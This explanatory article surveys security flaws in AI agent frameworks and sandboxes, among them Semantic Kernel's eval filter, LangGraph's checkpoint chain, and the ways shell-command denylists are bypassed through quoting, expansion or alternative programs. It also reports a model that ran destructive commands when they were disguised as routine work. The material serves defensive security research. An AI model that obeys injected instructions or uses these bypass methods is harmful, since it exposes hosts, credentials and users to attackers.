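# Vulnerabilities in AI agent frameworks and code-execution sandboxes

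## What agent frameworks and sandboxes are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, such as by opening files, querying databases, running programs or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. An agent framework is software that connects the model to tools, memory and other agents, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Many agents also write programs and run them within seconds, before anyone has read the code. These agents need a sandbox, an environment that restricts what code running inside it can read, change or contact.

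LangChain, CrewAI, Microsoft's open-source Semantic Kernel and OpenAI's Agents SDK are well-known frameworks. The sandbox is often a separate product from another company. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) lists built-in support for seven sandbox providers, including Cloudflare, Modal and E2B. E2B, founded in 2023, passed one billion sandbox starts in 2026. Some AI companies run the sandbox themselves and sell it with the model, as Microsoft does with Code Interpreter and Anthropic with its code execution tool.

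Researchhave found serious flaws in both frameworks and sandboxes. This raises the questions of how mature this software is compared with the operating systems, virtual machines and web servers it sits on, and whether it gives attackers an easier way into organisations than those systems do, including into the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Maturity alone doesn't determine how useful the software is to attackers, because they may be unable to reach immature software or may gain little from it, while fairly solid software can still be the easiest way in if it holds the credentials they need.

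### One request, from question to chart

In an example from Microsoft's Code Interpreter documentation, a user uploads a CSV file (a table saved as plain text) of quarterly results and asks the agent for a bar chart of operating profit in the transportation sector.

The framework sends this request to the model with a description of the available tools. A tool is a function the framework can run, and the description gives its name, purpose and arguments. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function runs Python code, and the argument is a short program the model has written to read the table and draw the chart. At this point the program is only text and has not run. The framework then parses the tool call, matches the name to a function and passes the arguments to that function.

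Microsoft's security researchers argue that the model is working as designed when it turns language into tool calls, and that the vulnerability lies in how far the framework and its tools trust the arguments they receive.

A careful framework passes the program to a control server instead of running it on its own host (the machine and operating system on which the framework or the sandbox runs). The control server starts sandboxes, sends them commands and collects results. In the OpenSandbox platform, for example, the server creates, pauses and terminates sandboxes, while a background program inside each sandbox executes code and transfers files. E2B's sandboxes contain a similar program, envd. According to the documentation for Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, envd accepts network requests to start processes and to upload or download files.

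The isolation engine sits below the control server and enforces the sandbox's boundary. Its most important job is to protect the host kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives every program its memory, files and network connections. An attacker who takes over the host kernel controls everything on that machine, including other users' sandboxes. Some engines let sandboxed code share the host kernel under restrictions, some put a substitute kernel between the code and the host kernel, and some, such as the Firecracker engine that E2B uses, start a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

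The Python program runs and saves the chart as an image inside the sandbox. The service gives the image an ID, and Microsoft's sample application uses that ID to download it into a folder on the user's own machine. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* also returns generated files by ID, from a sandbox with no internet access. Downloading a file this way moves the output of unchecked code outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* advises developers to review such files before moving them out, especially when the agent can read private documents.

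The framework hands the tool's output back to the model, which may request another tool call, perhaps to fix a mistake in the chart. The loop goes on until the model gives a final answer. Along the way the framework keeps saved state, which OpenAI's SDK divides into three parts:

- the framework's own record of the conversation, the approvals and the position in the task
- the data for reconnecting to an existing sandbox
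- snapshots of the sandbox's files, from which a fresh sandbox can start

A later run loads what an earlier run saved, so text or files that an attacker planted can remain after the run that brought them in ends.

### Where the credentials sit

Credentials are the passwords, API keys and tokens that let software act on someone's behalf. The model has none of its own, although it can repeat any secret that a developer puts in its prompt. The framework usually holds the most credentials, including a key for calling the model and often others for the mailboxes, databases and code repositories the agent works with. The control server needs authority over every sandbox it manages. Saved state should contain no secrets but can include them by accident. The isolation engine and the host kernel need no keys to outside services, but whoever controls the kernel can read the memory of programs that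 have them.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic changed the sandbox design of its hosted agent service. The first design put the session log, the sandbox and the "harness" (Anthropic's name for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls) in one place, so model-written code ran beside the credentials. An attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing what each token could do, but judged that this would rest on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. It instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Credentials for outside services are now kept in a vault, and a proxy fetches them and makes the call, so even the harness never receives them.

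OpenAI recommends a similar split, with login, billing and audit logs on the framework's side and only narrow credentials in the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that the agent generates can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service. That key permits nothing else, and the more powerful application key must stay outside the sandbox. *Sandbox security* also warns that keeping a secret in a secrets manager does not help if the developer then injects it into the sandbox, where generated code can read it.

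These are the two companies' accounts of how their systems should work. Developers can still build the older arrangement. OpenAI describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but prototypes often end up in long-term use.

### Prompt injection, remote code execution and sandbox escape

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the model reads and that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In the chart example, the text could sit in a cell of the uploaded table. The attack works because a model processes a user's instruction, a web page and a tool's output as the same kind of token, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers. Nothing in the architecture marks one as a command and another as data.

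An injection on its own changes only what the model writes. Rashidi distinguishes injection from what he calls execution security, which concerns what happens once the model's decision reaches the operating system. The attacker gains nothing from an injection if the surrounding software blocks the resulting action. Even a perfectly well-behaved model can do damage if nothing limits the actions it can take.

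Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine over a network. In most software, this is a serious security failure. But data-analysis agents are designed to run newly written code, so the danger depends on where that code runs. Sandboxes are built to contain hostile code, but on the host the same code can read the framework's keys and reach whatever the host can reach. Microsoft's researchers showed that in Semantic Kernel, before a fix, one prompt could be enough to start a program on the host.

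A sandbox escape is any route by which code or data from inside a sandbox causes effects outside it that the sandbox is meant to prevent. This definition is deliberately wide. It includes breaking the isolation engine, tricking a trusted helper outside the sandbox into writing a file where it should not, and sending data out through a network path that someone forgot to close. Transferring the chart to the user's folder is permitted, but it would become an escape if the code inside the sandbox could control where on the host the file was saved.

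### Two starting positions for an attacker

Some attackers can reach the framework over the network. Many frameworks run as web services, with a login page and an interface through which other programs send requests. An attacker who can connect to such a service can look for common web application flaws, such as a missing password check, without having to fool a model. This attacker can't reach a framework on a private network, or on a laptop that accepts no outside connections, unless they already have access to that network or laptop.

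Other attackers plant text for the agent to read in a web page, document, email or code repository. A firewall around the framework does little against this, because the agent fetches the text itself. However, the attacker must wait for an agent to find the text, and the attack works only if the model follows the planted instructions and the framework has a tool or flaw through which they can cause harm.

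Attackers can meet these conditions in practice. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, had a category for coding agents. Rashidi reports that its rules required contestants to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or a repository, during ordinary use of the agent. The rules excluded attacks that only got a model to produce forbidden output and attacks on agents running with their permission checks switched off. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

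One attacker can hold both positions. If a company puts an agent on its public website, anyone who types into the chat box both reaches the service and supplies text to the model. For either kind of attacker, Microsoft's researchers say developers should treat every tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

### How flaws are recorded and scored

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and give them time to prepare a fix before publishing their findings, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The flaw then normally receives a CVE, an entry in the public register of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-26030, for example, is one of two entries for the Semantic Kernel flaws that Microsoft's researchers reported.

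Most entries also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. In current versions of CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 up are "critical". An analyst scores a flaw by answering a fixed set of questions. Can the attacker work over a network, or only on the machine itself? Does the attack depend on special conditions, or on defeating a defence? Does a user have to do something for the attack to work? How badly does the flaw damage secrecy, integrity and availability, in the vulnerable system and in other systems?

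The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the system, explains how the answers become a score. The designers sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups by severity. They used the method that rates chess players to rank the groups, then fitted the ranking to the scale. A score therefore reflects how experts ranked severity. It does not measure the probability of attack, and a flaw rated 9 is not one and a half times as bad as a flaw rated 6.

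Some of the questions are hard to answer for agents. FIRST defines user interaction in terms of human users. If an agent opens a poisoned web page on a schedule, there seems to be no user interaction, but if a person asks the agent to summarise that page, there arguably is. Two careful analysts could therefore score the same flaw differently.

The larger limitation is that CVSS measures severity, not risk, according to both FIRST and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US standards agency's guide to the scores. Published scores usually rest on the base questions alone, which leave out how many copies of the software are in use, whether outsiders can reach them, what credentials they hold and whether anyone is attacking them. This is a serious omission for agent frameworks, because the same flaw gets the same base score on a student's laptop and on a server that holds credentials for a company's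 databases. Missing information can also raise a score, because NIST assumes the worst and assigns 10.0 when a vendor gives no details.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, called the KEV catalogue. CISA (2026) requires each submission to include a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on how to mitigate the flaw. An entry is thus strong evidence that attacks have happened, but a flaw's absence is much weaker evidence that they have not, since attacks may go unnoticed or the flaw may have no CVE number. In a directive of June 2026, CISA told federal agencies to set their patching priorities by four factors, which do not include the CVSS score: how exposed the system is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them.

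Scores are also becoming patchier. NIST's National Vulnerability Database once aimed to add a score and other details to every CVE. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would do so only for entries that meet certain criteria and would list the rest as lowest priority. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* attributes the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, which NIST could not keep up with even after processing a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. Even a serious recent flaw in an agent framework may therefore have no score from NIST, and its only score may come from the project that shipped it.

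## How model output becomes executable code in a framework

Code injection is a flaw in which a program runs an outsider's data as part of its own code. It usually happens when the program inserts the data into code it is building as text, then executes the result. Early web applications, for example, pasted whatever a visitor typed into a query written in SQL, the standard database language, so a visitor who typed pieces of SQL could change what the query did. Microsoft's security researchers see the same mistake in agents, now with a language model between the visitor and the query.

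In an agent framework, the injection takes three steps:

1. Untrusted text reaches the model.
2. The model copies part of that text into an argument of a tool call.
3. The framework, or the tool it runs, inserts the argument into a string and evaluates the string as code.

Step 2 is normal behaviour, since a request for hotels in Paris has to produce a tool call containing the word "Paris". The mistake is in step 3, because a string doesn't record which characters came from the developer and which came from the model. The code does what the developer intended when the argument is a plain word, but an argument containing program syntax lets the attacker write part of the program.

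That program then runs inside the framework's process on the host. Developers often sandbox an agent they expect to run generated code, but a developer who has built a hotel search has no obvious reason to add a sandbox.

### Semantic Kernel's search filter

Microsoft's researchers built a hotel search agent to demonstrate CVE-2026-26030 in Semantic Kernel. The agent kept its hotel records in the In-Memory Vector Store, a component that holds records in the program's memory and finds the ones closest in meaning to a query. Its search tool took a city name. When the model called the tool, the framework filtered out hotels in other cities, then ranked the rest by similarity to the request.

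The flaw was in the filter, which the framework built as a line of Python text defining a small function that compared each record's city with the requested one. The framework inserted the model's argument into that line without sanitizing it, then passed the result to `eval`, which executes text as code. The researchers wrote a prompt that made the model call the search tool with Python code in place of a city, and the framework ran the code on the host.

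To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to influence what the agent reads, and the agent must use the Search Plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. The flaw affects versions of the Python package before 1.39.4, which contains the fix. Microsoft disclosed it together with CVE-2026-25592, a separate flaw in how the framework moves files out of a sandbox.

MITRE's public record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), dates from 19 February 2026 and gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0. It recommends that anyone who can't upgrade keep the In-Memory Vector Store out of production systems. CISA added its own assessment to the record a day later. It knew of no exploitation and judged that the attack couldn't be automated but would give a successful attacker total control. On two of the four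 factors that CISA now uses to set patching priorities, the flaw looked less urgent than its score suggested.

Upgrading fixes the vulnerability but doesn't show whether anyone exploited it earlier. Microsoft advises operators to search the host's logs from the whole period when a vulnerable version was running. Signs of exploitation include unexpected programs started by the agent's process and unexplained outbound connections. An operator who finds any should treat the host as compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

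### Why the denylist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that someone might insert malicious code into the filter, and they guarded `eval` in three ways. The framework first parsed the filter into a syntax tree, a structure in which every name, comparison and function call is a separate node. It accepted only a single lambda expression, a short unnamed function, which ruled out import statements and other full blocks of code. It then searched the tree for names on a denylist of dangerous functions and attributes. Finally, it ran the filter without Python's built-in functions to limit what any code that passed the checks could do.

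The researchers got past all three. The structural check didn't help because a lambda expression can contain malicious code as easily as harmless code. The denylist lacked several of the names their code used. Removing the built-in functions made no difference because Python's objects are linked, so code can start from an ordinary value and follow the links through the type system to functions the developers thought they had removed. The researchers also noticed that the search covered only two kinds of node, so a forbidden name written in another syntactic form would have passed, although they didn't need that gap.

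Adding the missing names to the denylist would have stopped this attack but probably not the next one. Python lets a running program inspect its own parts and look them up by name, so code can reach most functions by many routes. A denylist has to block all of these routes, including those that later versions of Python and its libraries add, because an attacker needs only one.

### The four-layer fix

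The fix mostly reverses the logic and lists what a filter may contain:

- Only certain kinds of node may appear in the syntax tree, such as comparisons, true-or-false logic, arithmetic and fixed values.
- The filter may call only functions on an approved list.
- The filter may refer by name only to its own parameter, the record under examination.
- A denylist blocks the attributes that lead from an object into Python's class hierarchy.

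Three of the layers are allowlists, and the remaining denylist is a backstop. An attack that the developers never imagined now fails by default because the elements it needs aren't on the list. Allowlists work well here because a search filter only has to compare fields with values, which takes a short list of operations. If the developers have left out something useful, a search is rejected and they get a bug report, which is much less harmful than a compromised host.

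A framework can also avoid evaluating text as code. Database programmers dealt with SQL injection largely through parameterised queries, which send the query and its values to the database separately, so the database never runs a value as code. Similarly, a search tool can compare a record's city with the requested city in ordinary code instead of building a string to evaluate.

### From LangChain to systematic searches

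Flaws of this kind in agent frameworks go back at least to 2023, when several in LangChain received CVE identifiers. One of them, CVE-2023-29374, was in LLMMathChain, which answered maths questions by running code the model wrote. Semantic Kernel instead ran its own code with a model-supplied value inserted, but in both frameworks an attacker who could steer the model could execute code of their choice.

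*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) reported the first systematic search for these vulnerabilities. Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool that scans a framework's source code for chains of function calls leading from a function a user can reach to one that executes code. Their first preprint reported 13 flaws in six frameworks. They also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable. The work appeared at the CCS security conference in 2024.

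Reading Python source code often doesn't reveal which function a program will call, because the program decides that at run time. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests running agents with AgentFuzz, a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds another program varied inputs and watches for failures. Ordinary fuzzers alter inputs a few characters at a time, which is little use against software that expects a sensible request in English. AgentFuzz instead has a language model write a request that should trigger a particular tool, checks how close the agent came to a dangerous operation, and rewrites the request to get closer.

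The team ran it on 20 popular open-source agent applications that offered a web service. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them, including AutoGPT. All 34 were exploitable in practice, and 23 had received CVE numbers by publication. LLMSmith found 10 of these flaws in the same applications and raised 332 false alarms.

AgentFuzz also found that agent developers tended to protect dangerous operations by instructing the model, where developers of traditional software would use an allowlist in code. The prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, told the model to reject any request that posed a security risk. Exploiting 14 of the 34 flaws required getting around the model's instructions or safety training, and simple prompt injection was enough. The tests used GPT-4o. A current model might refuse more often, but the underlying operation would be just as dangerous.

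The team examined 83 places in the code that AgentFuzz had passed as safe to see what it had missed. In 78 of them, user input could not reach the dangerous operation. Four had effective limits on what could get through, such as accepting only whole numbers. The last was a flaw that AgentFuzz had missed, in which the application stored the attacker's text and executed it only in a later exchange of the same chat. Flaws spread over several steps remain harder to find, and *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends fuzzing to those that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence.

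None of these searches measures how much of the overall problem depends on the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches to determine whether an attack had to pass through a language model to work. It had to in only 41 cases. Another 75 were flaws in language-model software that an attacker could exploit without involving the model, and the remaining 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Their dataset, LiLCVE (for "LLM-in-the-loop"), contains the 116 flaws in the first two groups.

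Of the 41 flaws, 20 involved executing generated code or expressions, as in LLMMathChain. Seven involved generated database queries, seven involved the model choosing a harmful tool or argument, and seven arose when software displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. Just over half of the 41 were rated "critical", a larger share than in any of the comparison sets. This is to be expected of flaws that mostly lead to code execution, though the sample is small and the team left out cases where the evidence was unclear. Model-driven injection is therefore severe but accounts for a small part of the recorded flaws in AI software, most of which are familiar ones such as faulty file handling or missing authentication.

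These flaws are also hard to repair. When Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agent and model on LiLCVE, the success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws. Many patches stopped the attack or kept the feature working, but not both.

The same pattern has since appeared in MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 53 flaws in 45 servers. In 81% of the flaws, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks. One server's maintainers tried to fix such a flaw by filtering the web addresses that a tool would fetch, but a user soon pointed out that the filter could be bypassed.

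Shi and colleagues propose writing security guidance into the tool descriptions that the model reads, and having the model review each call before making it. In their tests this cut the success rate of attacks to 0.13%, a far better result than TaskWeaver's one-line instruction achieved. The approach is useful where nobody is maintaining the code, but it still relies on the model's judgement, and an attacker who can easily retry may need to succeed only once. Limiting an argument to whole numbers avoids this problem because the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

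### How filters on shell commands fare

The problem is more direct in coding agents. Many of them work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, so the model's output is a command from the start. The framework can't avoid executing commands, because that is the agent's purpose, but it can check each one first.

Agent frameworks usually block commands on a denylist, run those on an allowlist immediately, and ask the user to decide about everything else. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, because users approve 93% of requests and probably don't read them closely.

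Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists that developers had published on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, such as deleting a file, they assumed that the developer wanted to prevent that operation. The list is fragile if it lets through another command on the system that performs the same operation.

Their tool, ShellSieve, finds such commands by giving a language model the documentation for each program on a standard Linux system and prompting it for ways the program could carry out any of seven file operations, including reading, writing, copying and deleting. ShellSieve then runs each suggestion in a sandbox and keeps only those that work. To test a suggested way of reading a file, for example, it puts a random marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. The evaluation took three hours and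 cost $25.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists were fragile, depending on the file operation. The true figures may be higher, since the language model won't have covered every case. They may also be lower, because the rule for inferring intent is generous. Someone who blocks the most common delete command may only want to prevent accidents, and may know that other ways of deleting exist. Most of the lists came from little-known projects. Lists from the few projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars did somewhat better on some operations, but at least 44% of them were still fragile for each operation.

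The gaps arose mainly because authors overlooked less common programs and deliberately left versatile ones off the lists when the agent needed them for legitimate work. Programs that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. Most of the overlooked abilities appeared in short public summaries of what each program does, so obscure features were not the main problem. Completing the lists is hardly practical, because fully blocking file reading would mean adding 217 commands on average and would leave the agent barely able to read files.

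Even professionally maintained lists of dangerous programs can be incomplete. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and it sends these programs to a model for review even if the user's own allowlist would let them through. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

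ShellSieve used undisguised commands. *GuardFall*, a survey of 11 popular open-source agents published by the security company Adversa AI in June 2026, also covers disguised ones. The central problem it identifies is that a filter reads the command before the shell has finished rewriting it. Shells remove quotation marks, fill in variables and run nested commands before they execute a line, so the text the filter approves can differ from the command that runs.

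Adversa tested five classes of bypass. Four hide a forbidden command through quoting, variable expansion, command substitution or encoding. The fifth uses a different program, or a destructive option of a normally harmless program, which is the weakness Chen and Lin measured.

Ten of the 11 agents left a route from injected text to the host's shell, though for quite different reasons:

| Agents | Protection | How it fails |
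|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Pattern matching on the command's text | Disguised commands pass |
| Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Splitting the command into words before matching | Some nested commands and destructive options pass |
| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | A person approves each command or script | Users can switch approval off |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A container | A documented local mode runs commands on the host |

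So the figure of 10 out of 11 includes only five agents that had a filter to bypass. Those filters varied widely in effectiveness. All 16 of Adversa's test commands got past opencode's filter and 22 of 23 got past Goose's, but only 4 of 18 got past Roo-Code's and 2 of 13 got past Cline's when Cline used both an allowlist and a denylist.

The attack also requires the model to issue the harmful command and the agent to be running without human approval or outside its container. In Adversa's live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to run a destructive command but issued the same command when it looked like a routine part of the project. Running without approval is common in automated build systems, where nobody is present to approve commands. In at least one case, a malicious repository could contain a settings file that turned on automatic execution by itself. Adversa didn't test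 closed-source products such as Cursor or Claude Code.

### Allowlists, parsing and checks before each call

Continue, which parses commands instead of matching text, did best of the agents in Adversa's survey. It splits a command into words as the shell would, flags variables and anything that feeds data into a program able to run code, and evaluates nested commands separately. It then checks the command against a denylist of known destructive commands. In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked the user about each of Adversa's 24 live test commands.

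However, much of that protection depends on asking the user for approval. When Adversa switched Continue's command-line version to automatic mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and only the six on the denylist were blocked. Continue also asks about many harmless commands, because ordinary commands often contain variables and nested commands. Frequent questions encourage people to approve without reading or to turn on automatic mode. A framework can determine what a command will do far more reliably by parsing it than by matching text, but a person or some other mechanism must still decide whether the agent should run it.

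An allowlist can automate that decision if the permitted actions are narrow. Semantic Kernel's filter meets this condition, but a shell mostly doesn't. Adversa's live attacks on Cline and Roo-Code used a file-search program that the operator had allowlisted, with an option that deletes whatever the search finds. To block them, the allowlist would have had to cover the program's options as well as its name. Checking options is still not enough for a command that builds a project or runs its tests, because the command executes whatever code the project contains. If an agent is allowed to run the tests in a stranger's repository, only a sandbox limits what the stranger's code can do.

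A third approach is to check each tool call against a written policy before the framework carries it out. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport. Every agent has a signed "passport" that lists the actions it may take and the limits on them, such as a maximum payment. The framework pauses before each tool call and sends the details to a policy engine, which blocks the call if the passport is invalid, if the action isn't listed, if no policy covers it or if an argument breaks a rule. The decision doesn't involve a language model that persuasive text could manipulate. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

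Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, tested it in a public contest in which people tried to persuade a banking agent to transfer money. 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy, but none of the 879 attempts under a strict policy did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

The drop in attack success from 74.6% to 0% is less impressive than it sounds. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, so the "successful" attacks broke no rule. The strict policy gave the agent no permission to pay at all, so it couldn't make a wrong payment. The contestants also chose which level to attack. The result shows that the engine enforced its policy under attack, but not whether an agent can stay both useful and safe.

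A follow-up study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), tests that more directly by replaying 4,371 of the contestants' attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the policy check. At the three levels where the policy allowed payments to some recipients and not others, the models without the check made only 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, or about 0.2%. With the check, they made none in 69,297 trials, while more than 25,000 payments still went through. Uchibeke limits the finding to payments and says it is not evidence about code execution.

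Extending it that far would be risky. A rule can check a payment's recipient and amount. In the Semantic Kernel attack, the tool call was a hotel search, which the agent was supposed to make, so a policy that checked only whether the agent may search for hotels would have allowed it. The policy would have needed a rule about the city argument, for example that it must match a known city, and a developer who had thought of that rule could have put it in the tool.

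A policy can also fail because its author was dishonest or made a mistake. Rashidi points out that every enforcement scheme in his survey assumes an honest author, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy itself. Chen and Lin's denylists suggest that such mistakes are common.

The Open Agent Passport also assumes that the framework is intact and consults the policy engine before each call. Code injection undermines this assumption because the attacker's code runs inside the framework and can act without making a tool call. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a related design, moves the decision to a separate machine, where an attacker on the agent's host can't alter the policy. The paper acknowledges that a fully compromised framework can still skip the check, and that a series of permitted calls can together cause harm. A remote check restrains a compromised framework only if the framework can't act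 without it, for instance because the credentials for outside services are stored on the other side of the check, as they are in Anthropic's hosted agent service.

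## Ordinary web-application flaws in agent frameworks

Many flaws in agent frameworks have nothing to do with turning a model's output into code. An attacker could exploit most of the language-model software flaws in Ma and colleagues' dataset without involving the model. A framework does much of the same work as any web application: it stores records in a database, opens files, fetches web pages and answers requests over a network. Developers have been making the same mistakes in this work for decades, and five of them recur in agent frameworks:

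- SQL injection, the flaw that let visitors to early web applications rewrite database queries, tends to affect the code that searches an agent's saved state.
- Unsafe deserialization is a flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from stored data and lets that data determine which code runs. It tends to affect the code that loads saved state.
- Path traversal is a flaw that lets outsiders reach files beyond the folder a program is meant to use, by supplying a path that leads out of it. It tends to affect tools that read or write documents.
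- Server-side request forgery is a flaw that makes a server send requests to addresses an outsider chooses, including private ones that the outsider can't reach directly. It tends to affect tools that fetch web pages.
- Missing authentication is a flaw in which a service carries out requests without checking who sent them. It tends to affect the interfaces that developers use to build and test agents.

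### How a forged checkpoint ran code in LangGraph

LangGraph is an open-source framework, built on LangChain, for agents that work through a task in many steps. After each step it can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, so that the agent can resume after an interruption or return to an earlier point. A component called a checkpointer writes checkpoints to a database and reads them back. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes two flaws that affected the checkpointer for SQLite, a database that an application can keep in a single file. Porat, a researcher at the security company Check Point, showed that an attacker could combine the two flaws to run code on the server.

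The first flaw, CVE-2025-67644, was in the search function. Each checkpoint records details such as the user and the step number. An application can filter an agent's history by the name of a field and its value, such as "user" and "Alice". The checkpointer passed the values to the database separately, as a parameterised query should, but it inserted the field names directly into the text of the query. An attacker who could choose a field name could therefore rewrite part of the query. The developers may have assumed that only a programmer would choose field names.

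Porat used this to make a database query return a forged checkpoint that was not in the table. The attack wrote nothing to the database, but the checkpointer loaded the forged row as it would any other.

Loading a checkpoint means deserializing it. By default, LangGraph disabled pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when loaded. It accepted MessagePack, a format that normally holds only plain data such as numbers and text, but which LangGraph's developers had extended to store Python objects. To rebuild an object, the extension read a function name and an argument from the stored data, then called the function with that argument. The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was that the extension accepted any function Python could import, including ones that run operating-system commands. This restored much of the danger that disabling pickle had removed.

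An attacker can trigger the chain with a request to the application, without a language model. It works where a team hosts LangGraph itself, uses the SQLite checkpointer and lets users control the history filter, for example through a search page for past conversations. The checkpointer for Redis, another database, had a similar injection flaw, CVE-2026-27022. LangChain's own hosting service was not vulnerable because it uses PostgreSQL. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but that figure is a poor guide to how many applications were exposed, since one team may download it many times and never let users control the filter.

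The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, lists CVSS scores of 7.3 for the query flaw and 6.8 for the loading flaw, both well below "critical". *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), an article on Check Point's research, explains that the public advisory for the loading flaw assumes an attacker must first find a way to introduce a malicious checkpoint. The query flaw provided one. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so neither score reflects that the two together allow remote code execution, and an operator who patched in order of score could have left both until later.

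Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite query flaw three weeks later, which was enough to break the chain, but didn't release the fix for the loading flaw until 5 March 2026. The fixes are in separate packages, so operators have to check for version 3.0.1 of the SQLite checkpointer, 1.0.2 of the Redis checkpointer and 1.0.10 of LangGraph itself. LangChain also corrected places where the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers inserted values such as the maximum number of results directly into queries. The code declared these values as whole numbers, but Python doesn't enforce such declarations, so an attacker could have supplied text.

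Other researchers independently found both main flaws in November and December 2025. An attacker reading the same public code could presumably have found them too, although the advisory for the loading flaw listed no known exploitation.

A successful attacker would gain much more than from an ordinary prompt injection, which affects a single session. Check Point notes that whoever controls the server can read every conversation the agent has processed, change its later behavior, and use its access to reach other internal systems.

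### Check Point's findings in other frameworks

Porat and his colleague Shahar Tal presented their research on agent frameworks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. *The Runtime Is the Bug*, which draws on The Register's report of the talk, counts eleven vulnerabilities across LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Tal gives larger totals, 21 findings and 12 CVEs, in *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, a Claroty podcast interview about a year of audits that also covered Cloudflare.

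The researchers chose frameworks because a flaw in a framework may affect every agent built on it, while a flaw in one tool affects only the agents that use it. Tal says that nearly every framework they examined had a serious flaw, and that most of the flaws were of kinds programmers have known how to prevent for 20 years. The flaws included server-side request forgery, path traversal and use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Most were simple to fix because they came from a missing check or a wrong calculation.

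Unsafe deserialization appeared in at least three of the six frameworks. In LangChain, which saves an agent's state as JSON, the researchers asked an agent to make a tool call with harmless-looking arguments. When LangChain later loaded its record of the call, it created a Python object of a type the attacker had chosen. The request contained no obviously malicious instruction for a prompt-injection filter to catch.

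Tal describes the result as remote code execution and says the attack didn't depend on which tools the agent had. However, creating an object of the attacker's choice doesn't always lead to code execution. Porat notes that it doesn't in the case of the JSON loader in LangGraph's checkpointer, which he had examined in earlier research.

In Microsoft Agent Framework, an attacker could use prompt injection to place malicious data in a checkpoint. The attack ran only when another user rewound a session to an earlier point, which made the framework load the checkpoint and execute the attacker's code on the server. Nothing that user typed would have looked suspicious. Microsoft paid a $10,000 bounty and, according to Tal, replaced the framework's method of saving state. It issued no CVE because the framework was not yet generally available.

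Google was slower to respond to a flaw in ADK. The framework included a development assistant that could write files, and Check Point found a way to make it write Python code that the server would later run with access to the ADK process's credentials. *The Runtime Is the Bug* cites The Register's report that Google initially disputed the finding, then changed the software and paid $3,133.70, but it found no statement from Google confirming all of these events.

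*Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) adds that the assistant required no login by default, that ADK's command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud also put the assistant online, and that Google's fix was only partial. These details need confirmation, because Callahan appears to be an AI writer and the article cites the same Register report.

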